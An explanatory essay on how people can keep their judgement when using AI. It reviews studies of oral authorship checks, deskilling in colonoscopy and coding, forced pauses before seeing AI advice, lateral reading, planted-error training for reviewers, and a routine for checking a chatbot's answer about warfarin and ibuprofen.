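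Drafts aren't conclusive evidence of who wrote an assignment. A student who used a chatbot could retype its answer slowly or ask it for a rough version, while a student who did the work may have deleted their notes. At the University of Melbourne, academic integrity officers ask many students for drafts, notes and editing histories, and also ask them to explain their work aloud, according to the student magazine Farrago.

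### How well oral questions work

Universities have long questioned doctoral students in person about their theses. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) explains that this lets examiners judge whether the work is original and whether the student understands the subject, but takes too much time to use for all student work. Students can rehearse their answers, and *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) notes that the method's success depends on the interviewer's skill, though follow-up questions can usually expose a prepared explanation.

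Failing to explain one's work is weak evidence of not having written it. Before ChatGPT existed, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen asked beginners about small programs they had just submitted, and a third struggled (*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, 2021). Suppose that a third of students who wrote their own work fail such questions, and that everyone who pasted their work fails too. If one student in ten pasted their work, only 25% of those who fail will have pasted it. The other 75%, like Carl, will have written their own.

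*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI examiner questioned 247 students in an operating systems course in Israel about programs they had submitted. Students could use AI to write the code. In a room supervised by camera, each student had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about particular lines, and a good answer led to a harder question. The system scored understanding and authorship separately. The answers made up 75% of the grade and code quality 25%, while the authorship rating didn't count.

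The quality of students' code was almost uncorrelated with how well they could explain it (−0.07). Explanation scores did correlate with students' average degree grades (0.42). This suggests that the questions measured something academic that the code didn't, though it could partly be skill at writing quick answers. Sarne and colleagues haven't compared the scores with human examiners'. Students appealed against five examination scores, and staff upheld all five appeals.

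The system recorded authorship as "not established" in 19 of 461 examinations. In one of them, the student couldn't explain a command that stopped a loop in their program, and then said they hadn't written the line. In another case, the code looked very much like AI output, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92, and the system recorded authorship as established. That student may have written the code, or may have studied what an AI wrote. Nobody had an independent record of who wrote what, so the trial can't show how often the authorship ratings were right.

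Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to oral examinations. The AI models cost at most $1.37 per examination on average, whereas staff in another course, cited by Sarne and colleagues, spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral examinations. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) argues that a scripted answer fails within one or two follow-up questions, and that a student who rehearses until they can answer anything has learned the material. The second point is convincing if the aim is to test understanding, but it doesn't help decide whether the student broke a rule against using AI.

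Oral questioning would be even less conclusive in publishing, because a novelist can talk for hours about a plot they invented even if a chatbot wrote the sentences. Dated drafts therefore matter more. Messages from 2021 can show that a book was under way before ChatGPT was released, but not who wrote the final wording.

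## Trials of habits that keep judgement in use

Oral questions can reveal that a student never learned the material behind an essay. Working adults could have similar gaps if a machine does part of their job. They may lose skills or never learn them in the first place, including the skill of spotting the machine's mistakes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes these two risks because a study of experienced workers can't show what happens to beginners.

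### Whether a practised skill fades

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did about half their examinations without it.

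In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of their unaided examinations (145 of 648). The drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the software caused the drop, doing every other examination unaided was not enough to protect the doctors' skill.

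A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. One large change here was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, but the reason was unknown for 37% of patients. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the date alone determined which patients had unaided examinations.

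Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than the 28.4% they had managed unaided before it arrived. In randomised trials, such software raises the rate by about eight points. A change in the patients would explain why both rates were low after the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. Data from the same months at similar centres that didn't adopt the software would help to settle this.

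A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used detection software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After giving it up |
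|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided rate had changed significantly. This doesn't contradict the Polish result outright, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone.

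The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. On average, the less experienced doctors reached the last phase nearly two years after they began, so gains from ordinary practice may have hidden some loss. Together, the two studies make a temporary loss plausible but don't establish one.

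### Learning with and without AI

The evidence on beginners is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

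The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who hadn't, a difference of about 15 percentage points. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports averages of around 50% with AI and 65% without. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average. But all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

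The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which programmers have to do when checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
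|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

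The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without AI, and took no longer. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen the better methods. The highest-scoring group had only two people. A programmer who will never use Trio again loses little by having the AI write everything.

### Giving up sooner

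People may also try less hard after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some could use GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, while working through a series of problems, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem without penalty.

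| Problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without ever having AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

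Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. Practice could also explain part of the result, since the people without AI had just worked through a series of problems by themselves. The final problems came immediately after participants lost access to the AI, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Again, people chose their own method, but the groups had done about equally well on the first test. The paper also cites a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed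 to tutor them prevented some of the harm.

These findings suggest that people who want to learn something should ask for explanations or hints before they ask for the answer. Doing so takes some extra time, which is probably wasted on a task they will never repeat. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that the findings don't prove AI is eroding people's skills at scale.

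### Answering before the AI does

People can also protect their judgement by using it before they see the machine's answer. Designers call features that make people stop and think "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

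| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forced pauses reduced overreliance, but people made to pause still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting. People also found the system more complex when it made them pause.

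The pauses did not improve overall accuracy, which implies they did some harm when the AI was right. The figures in the table suggest that on those questions, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a pause and 72% without one. This difference is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, and people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forced pauses would lower their overall accuracy by about four percentage points.

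Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forced pauses failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The pauses were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Before giving their verdict, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and others answered no questions.

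People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the paper's summary describes these questions as the most effective at reducing overreliance. But the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group given "what if" questions, not the group given no questions. In a statistical model that adjusted for the task and people's traits, those who looked for assumptions were less likely to judge the drafts correctly than those given no questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for using either kind of question.

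The benefit of working alone first may depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for all of that time, only the first third, only the last third, or not at all.

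When people had 30 minutes, those who started alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had the chatbot from the start. With only 10 minutes, those who started with the chatbot wrote better essays. The groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, so people probably couldn't have told which approach was working.

Committing to an answer can also make people too attached to it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which one of 27 people disagreed with an AI. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers controlled for which answer was right. A person who is confident and wrong could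 therefore reject a correct answer.

Answering first doesn't fully protect people from an AI's influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before seeing an AI's estimate. They then moved about halfway towards the AI's figure on average, and it influenced them both when following it would improve their estimate and when it would make it worse.

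Writing down a first answer takes only a few seconds and doesn't depend on the style of a particular model, so it should work as well with next year's chatbots as with today's. It's much less certain that people would keep doing it. These experiments forced the pause on people and didn't test whether they continued on their own. In an early pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning.

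### Leaving the page to check the source

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about it before reading it closely. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where a professional-looking logo or web address could mislead them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and searched for the organisation behind the site. They reached better conclusions in much less time.

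Students can learn to read laterally. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, reports a trial with 499 high school students in one school district. Some classes had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading, while similar classes had their usual lessons. The students taught lateral reading improved significantly more at judging whether online sources were credible. But the researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so the teachers or students may have differed in other ways. The improvement also doesn't show that students will still read laterally a year later.

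The habit needs some adjustment for chatbots. A chatbot's answer has no author to look up, but it often names sources whose reputation the reader can check. For example, a chatbot might say that a supplement is safe with warfarin and cite the "Institute for Natural Circulation" (an invented name). Searching for the supplement and "safe with warfarin" may bring up sellers' pages that repeat the claim. Searching for the institute instead may show that a supplement company runs it.

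This distinction may explain why Yazan and colleagues' participants gained so little from opening more web pages. Many of them seem to have looked for pages that agreed with the chatbot, whereas lateral reading means checking whether a page is trustworthy. No trial described here tests that explanation. Lateral reading should still work well on text from new models, because it doesn't rely on signs that a machine wrote the text.

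Looking up a source's reputation can still lead people to reject something true. A good local clinic may have almost no online reputation, and a search for any large health agency will turn up angry critics. Finding nothing about a source is a reason to look for a better-known one, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The search takes a minute or two, so it makes most sense when the answer depends on that source.

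### Practice at spotting machine-made items

People who want to recognise machine-made content could practise on examples and find out after each one whether they were right. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues gave people about five minutes of training on common faults in AI-generated faces, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary ability caught 31% of the fake faces without training, while a separate group who had the training caught 51%. Among super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, training raised the share caught from 41% to 64%.

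That is a large improvement for a five-minute lesson, but people started from a very low level. Catching 51% of fakes is useful only if people wrongly flag far fewer than 51% of real faces, and a lesson on what fakes look like could make people more suspicious of all faces without making them better at telling real from fake.

This training is also likely to go out of date. Newer image generators make fewer mistakes with teeth, and people who have learned to look for them may feel reassured when they find none. Russell and colleagues' Annotator 3 had the same problem with text from a newer model. For most people, using a detector or checking a provenance record is probably a better use of time than practising regularly on each new model.

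### Planted errors

People who check for errors can lose the habit of finding them when errors are rare. Airports deal with this through threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The software then reveals that the weapon was artificial, whether the screener reported it or missed it. Screeners therefore see more weapons than passengers carry, and they learn when they have missed one, which rarely happens with real weapons.

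The best evidence comes from the laboratory. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. People stayed readier to report a target when they went back to searching images that rarely contained one, with no feedback.

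An organisation could do the same for staff who check AI answers. The cost is partly the extra reading and partly the good answers they reject, because people who become readier to report an error will also raise more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose an employee reviews 1,000 AI-written replies to customers each week, and ten are wrong. The company adds 50 replies with planted errors:

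| | Without planted errors | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to read | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Real errors caught | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Good replies rejected | 20 of 990 | 50 of 990 |

The planted errors help the employee catch two more real ones, but the employee has to read 50 extra replies and rewrites 30 more good ones. If reading a reply costs $1 and rewriting one costs $10, the scheme costs $350 a week. It is worth running if a wrong reply costs the company more than $175. A wrong reply about a refund on an air ticket might cost that much, but one about opening hours would not.

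Planted errors can stay relevant as models change if the company bases them on mistakes the current model makes. An old collection of invented court cases would train people to look for a fault that has become rarer. The effect probably has to be renewed regularly. The company also has to remove every planted error before the reply reaches a customer.

The company can also use planted errors to measure how often its checkers miss mistakes. Without them, it sees only the errors that somebody caught. People can't easily surprise themselves with planted errors, but colleagues can plant them for each other.

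### Why general warnings disappoint

Telling people that AI makes mistakes takes much less effort than any of these habits, but it doesn't seem to work well. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, a message designed to discredit AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, but did not significantly reduce how much a particular piece of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning.

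People can believe a warning that AI is often wrong and still have no reason to doubt the claim in front of them, because the warning doesn't identify the false sentence or supply the correct fact. Spearing and colleagues had more success with debunking, which meant correcting the specific misinformation after people had read it. But someone has to find the error first, so debunking can't replace checking.

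A general warning may also do harm if it lowers trust in accurate answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people received AI advice on logic questions and on estimating numbers from images. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the AI's uncertain words highlighted, and some saw advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but none generally helped people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

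A warning about a particular weakness is more useful than a general one. For instance, a voter who reads "this chatbot often misses changes to voting deadlines" knows to check the deadline and has no added reason to doubt the rest of the answer. The warning will become misleading if the company fixes the problem and doesn't update the notice.

### A routine for the medicine question

Suppose the person on warfarin has a sore back and is about to ask a chatbot whether they can take the ibuprofen in their cupboard. The following routine combines the quicker habits, with estimated times.

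| Step | What the person does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says what they think before asking, even if it is "I don't know" | 5 seconds |
| 2 | Asks the chatbot, giving the names and doses of all their medicines and any history of ulcers or bleeding | 45 seconds |
| 3 | Puts the answer in one sentence of their own | 10 seconds |
| 4 | Looks for warfarin or "blood thinners" in the leaflet from the ibuprofen packet | 2 minutes |
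| 5 | If anything is still unclear, phones a pharmacist before taking a tablet | 10 minutes |

The first step has only mixed support from trials, but it takes almost no effort and gives the person something to compare with the chatbot's answer. "I don't know" is a useful response, because it reminds them that they can't judge the chatbot's answer by how sensible it sounds.

The second step matters because people often get less from a chatbot than it could give them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public used chatbots to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the models alone did so in 94.9%. The models are now old, but a current one still can't take account of a condition the user hasn't mentioned, such as a stomach ulcer.

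In the third step, the person might say, "I shouldn't take ibuprofen because taking it with warfarin makes bleeding more likely." If they can't restate the answer, they should disregard it and ask a pharmacist.

The leaflet in the fourth step provides evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot. If the person has thrown it away, they can search for the official leaflet by the medicine's name. If they find an unfamiliar health website instead, this is the time to read laterally and look up who runs it.

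If the chatbot and the leaflet both advise against ibuprofen, the person can accept that and stop checking, though they may want to ask the pharmacist what they can take for their sore back instead. If the chatbot says ibuprofen is fine but the leaflet mentions blood thinners, they should phone before taking anything. They should also phone if the leaflet is hard to follow, or if they have a history of bleeding that it doesn't cover.

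The first four steps take three minutes, which cost $1 for someone who values their time at $20 an hour. If a serious bleed would cost them $50,000 and the routine catches four in five wrong answers, the routine is worth doing even when only one such answer in 40,000 is wrong. It is not worth doing to check which year a film came out.

No trial described here has tested the whole routine. People may abandon it if they try to apply it to everything, and it is easier to keep up if they use it only on a few occasions, such as before taking a medicine for the first time. Once the pharmacist has answered, the person doesn't need to repeat the routine for the same two medicines unless a dose, their health or their other medicines change.
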